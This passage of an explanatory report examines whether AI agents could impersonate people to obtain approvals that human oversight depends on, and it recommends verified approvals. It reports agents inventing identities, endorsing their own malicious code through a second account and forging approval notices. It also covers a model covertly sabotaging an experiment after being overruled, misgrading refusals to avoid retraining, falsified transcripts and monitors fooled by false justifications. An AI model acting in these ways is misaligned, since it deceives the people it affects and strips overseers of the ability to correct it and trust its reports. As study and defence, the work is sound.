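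With a login bound to the genuine site, such as a passkey, the user's device holds a secret key and uses it only with the website where the user registered it. If Lind follows a link to a perfect copy of the garden's login page, the address doesn't match and her device provides nothing the attacker could use. This protection works even if Lind fully believes the email, so a more persuasive model wouldn't help the attacker at this step. Both main phishing trials counted clicks, so their results would have been the same even if every recipient had used a passkey.

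Passkeys don't help if the organization still accepts a weaker login or if malicious software controls the device. An attacker may also persuade someone to grant access through a genuine login page, as in the "device code" attacks that SpyCloud describes. Some attackers ask the help desk for access instead. According to Keepnet, the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts began with a ten-minute call to its help desk and cost an estimated $100 million.

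Limiting what each account can do reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. Czybik and colleagues recommend giving each account only the access its owner needs and dividing an organization's network so an intruder can't move freely between systems. For example, the garden could let Lind propose a shipment of seeds but require a colleague to approve it. An attacker with Lind's password would then have to deceive the colleague too, which might not be very hard because a request from Lind's real account would look genuine.

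The colleague could check whether Lind really sent the message by calling a number from the staff directory. This exposes even a flawless imitation if the real person answers, but it works only if the recipient chooses the channel. The Arup employee doubted the email but was deceived in a video meeting that the fraudsters had arranged. People also have to make the call even when the supposed director says there is no time. Keepnet therefore suggests that companies measure how far a conversation gets before anyone verifies it, as well as who clicked.

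## Could an AI system use impersonation to gain access that human oversight depends on?

In every phishing trial, people built the system, chose the targets and set the goal. Some researchers worry that an AI system could, without being told to, pose as a colleague or superior to get an approval or an account that people use to keep it in check. The phishing results support parts of this worry. The evidence for the rest comes from accidents and simulations, most of them from the summer and autumn of 2026.

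### What oversight rests on

Human oversight is people's ability to watch, correct and stop an AI system. In practice it comes down to a few powers, which an organization attaches to particular people and their accounts. Suppose the botanic garden gives an AI agent the job of planning seed shipments. Four powers keep the agent in check:

- Mara Lind has to approve each shipment before it leaves.
- The system administrator decides which databases and mailboxes the agent can use.
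- An auditor can read the records of what the agent did.
- The director can have the agent switched off.

If Lind approves a shipment by logging into the shipping system, nobody has to judge whether a message is really from her. But people often handle approvals, requests and explanations by email or chat. The administrator may give the agent access to another database because the director seems to have asked for it, or the auditor may skip a week of records because Lind seems to have explained that it was a test. Oversight then depends on whether the administrator and the auditor are right about who wrote to them.

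### The argument in six premises

For a model to weaken oversight by impersonating someone, six things have to be true in the same case.

1. *The model can write a convincing message.* The phishing trials support this for messages from plausible strangers and for a generic note in a supervisor's name. Whether a model could pass as a particular person with that person's close colleagues is much less certain.
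2. *It can find the right person and a suitable pretext.* The trials support this in part, although the software in Braunschweig found nothing about nearly half of the employees. Organizations also seldom publish who can change an AI agent's permissions.
3. *It can send the message.* Researchers provided the sending accounts in the phishing trials. Agents with internet access have since opened accounts and sent emails on their own, but not reliably. In simulations by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, many attempts ended because the model could not open an account.
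4. *The person will do what the message asks.* The trials measured clicks and sometimes password entry. Changing an AI system's permissions is a bigger step, and none of the trials tested people whose job was to guard such a system.
5. *The access weakens oversight.* This depends on how the organization assigns permissions. Most mailboxes control nothing of the kind, and no phishing trial tested it.
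6. *The model would attempt this without being told to.* The phishing trials have no bearing on this, because people decided that the models should deceive.

### An agent that invented people to get an approval

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has documented a case that comes close to this. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

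In the most serious run, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for a way into the simulated network. It found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. The agent needed approval from the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept.

According to Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post that quotes AISI's technical report, the agent emailed both maintainers under invented identities. It also opened a second account, where it posed as another person and endorsed the change, and left a false automated notice for other AI agents stating that the change already had approval. A member of the public, whom the trade news site SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and used its second account to contradict him. A maintainer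 refused the change.

The agent therefore tried to get a person's approval through deception, which nobody had told it to use. But it posed as invented strangers rather than someone the maintainers knew. The approval also protected a piece of software, whereas the worry about oversight is about approvals that limit the agent itself.

AISI made the attack easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. But the conditions explain how the agent could reach real people better than they explain why it deceived them, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions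 it needed to solve the exercise properly.

It is also unclear whether the agent believed the maintainers were real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the rest of the task from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

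Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was part of the exercise. One reason it gave for this claim was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, but many real programmers do too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finished tasks encourages it, though they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to show this. Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, asking it whether it would deceive someone is a poor test of whether it will.

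### How often do models behave this way?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. Another model simulated the network and any people the agent contacted. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
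|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These rates do not measure what the models would do in ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, switched off the filters against hacking, and gave the models a hacking task. GPT-6 Astra also labelled the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it might act differently when it treats its surroundings as real.

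Anthropic's later models may have had low rates because they recognized the test, which also makes their results hard to interpret. They raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the later models mostly said the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

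The simulations also show how an approval can fail without an impostor. Souly and colleagues examined ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. The model asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and an automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, GPT-6 Astra acted against outsiders in 4 of 49 runs, compared with 26 of 50 without it.

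### What the laboratories have reported

Most of the other cases that AI companies have disclosed do not involve posing as a particular person. One example is the false police tip in Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form, posing as a witness who remembered seeing someone in the area.

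Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The model did not impersonate a colleague, and the tip gave it no access to anything. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so the tip looks more like a thoughtless completion of a task than a plan to mislead the police. The 72 days Anthropic took to discover it are more worrying for oversight.

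In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Early in 2026, it called the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*. Much of its confidence came from the record of earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. In a news item on the same findings, the Indian broker Upstox reported that Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorization during internal trials and sometimes falsified the results of failed tools.

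*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that the company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs (two in a million) from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. A company whose agents produce ten million outputs a day could still get up to 20 dishonest ones daily, and the figure includes only the dishonesty that the monitor recognized.

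In the largest incident of 2026, AI agents mainly tried to deceive software. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to trick the program that scored the test. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of the report thanked one agent for vetoing a "social engineering plan", so the agents may also have considered deceiving people.

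### An agent inside the organization

An outside attacker has to guess how an organization works from public pages and usually writes from an unfamiliar address. An AI agent working inside the organization may have read months of internal chat, so it may know which project is late and who is on holiday. It may also send messages from genuine accounts. If Lind lets an agent write and send her email, recipients cannot tell whether a request from her address came from her or from the agent. The agent would rarely include the kind of wrong details that made employees suspicious in the survey of 180.

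But an agent with that much access may not need to impersonate anyone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated job as the main research agent on an AI company's project. The agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post. In 11 of 20 simulations (95% confidence interval about 34% to 74%), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect or did something else, while presenting it as legitimate. In eight others it intervened without permission but told the team. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. The other ten models never did, but zero cases in 20 simulations is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

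In the researchers' most detailed example, Gemini used its own account and existing permissions. It acknowledged the change only when the project lead asked exactly what had run. Impersonation would become useful to such an agent when it needed further permissions that only a person could grant.

An agent can also mislead its overseers in the reports it writes for them. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 86% of the time when the researchers told it that the correct grade would help train such refusals out of future models, and 17% of the time when they told it that the wrong grade would. The researchers had selected cases in which Claude models tend to regard the refusal as morally right, so the figures do not apply to grading in general.

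An organization has some controls over an AI agent working inside it that it lacks over an outsider. It can record what the agent does and hold back a message before it leaves. When an agent running a small vending business in Anthropic's offices wrote an email to the FBI about a supposed fraud, staff who monitored its outgoing messages did not let the email go, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. Anthropic has also built software for its test environments that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Colleagues can also check with each other about a suspicious request, and if the agent wrote it, the organization can switch the agent off, which it could not do to a criminal abroad.

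Records help only if someone reads them in time and can trust them. AISI's attack began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitoring system may also accept an agent's false justification. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

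### Why a few overseers differ from thousands of recipients

An impostor who wants to change an AI agent's permissions has to convince one of perhaps three or four people and can't rely on reaching thousands. The quality of each message therefore matters more than its cost.

It also matters that the same few people see every attempt. Suppose an overseer grants a false request with probability *s*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If these chances stay constant and a report puts an end to the attempts, the chance that the impostor ever succeeds, however many messages it sends, is at most

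*s* / (*s* + *r*).

If an overseer grants 2% of false requests and reports 10%, an impostor who keeps trying until reported will succeed about 17% of the time. If the overseer reports 40%, the figure falls to about 5%. If the overseer reports none, the impostor will eventually succeed, even though each request has only a 2% chance. These percentages are invented because nobody has measured how often overseers grant false requests, and click rates from phishing trials are not a substitute. The calculation still shows that an overseer who quietly deletes suspicious requests provides much less protection than one who reports them.

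Requiring two people to approve a change helps, but the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first has agreed. If each grants 10% of false requests and they decide independently, 1% of false requests will get both approvals. If the second instead grants half of the false requests that the first has granted, 5% will get both.

Having few overseers also makes strong protection practical. An organization can give four overseers special login devices, introduce them to each other and agree that none of them will act on an emailed request. Maintaining such rules for thousands of employees would be much harder. But an overseer who handles hundreds of routine requests a day may start to approve them by habit, and an agent inside the organization could learn which requests get little attention.

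### An early route to loss of control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Those who see recent incidents as a step towards it stress that agents acted against their developers' intentions at scale, without anyone asking them to. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the incidents as warnings and describes agents that seemed to sense they were doing something bad but rationalized it. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

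Most of this evidence concerns hacking. The main evidence on deceiving people to get an approval is AISI's incident and the simulations based on it. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Sceptics may reply that models may be able to do such things but have shown no inclination to, though this was easier to defend before July 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that models' success rate in AISI's tests of their ability to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it reported no evidence that models tried to copy themselves, or to underperform deliberately in tests, of their own accord. AISI's incident then showed that a model may deceive real people without being told to. It did not show that a model would pose as a known superior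 to escape oversight, since the agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set.

That distinction is only slightly reassuring, because an agent could treat an overseer's refusal as an obstacle to its task, just as this one treated a maintainer's refusal. A model could therefore attack the approval process without wanting to be free of human control. However, Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking exercises and do not know whether the behaviour carries over to other work, so an agent that plans seed shipments, for example, may never behave this way.

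Another reply is that ordinary security is enough. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post on the website of the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome of such incidents. AISI partly agrees, because human review and caution about unfamiliar code stopped the worst of what its agents attempted.

An identity check on the messages alone would probably not have stopped the GitHub attack. The endorsement came from the account it claimed to come from, but no person was behind that account. Open-source projects accept contributions from strangers, so their maintainers have to judge the code. But an AI system has only a few overseers, and the organization knows them in advance. Identity checks should therefore work much better for oversight than on GitHub, as long as the organization never makes exceptions for urgent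 requests.

### What an approval should rest on

Approvals should depend on verified identity, not on a familiar name, writing style or voice. In the garden, Lind would log in with a passkey and confirm one particular shipment in the shipping system, and the agent would have no access to her login. An email in her style or a call in her voice would not count as approval. Changes to the agent's permissions need the same protection. Requests to stop the agent can be easier to make, because a needless pause usually does less harm than falsely obtained permission. Any employee might be allowed to pause the agent, while only a verified overseer could restart it.

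The system also needs to reject anything that only resembles an approval, such as silence, an automatic reply or a note that someone else has already agreed. GPT-6 Astra treated an automatic reply as permission, and the agent on GitHub forged a notice of approval. The check should run in software that the agent cannot change, because Varonis's test of an email agent showed that written instructions to the agent are not enough to enforce it.

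Even a verified approval shows only that Lind agreed, and she may have misunderstood the request. An agent can send her a misleading request under its own name, so before she confirms a shipment, she needs to see its contents and destination in records that the agent did not write.
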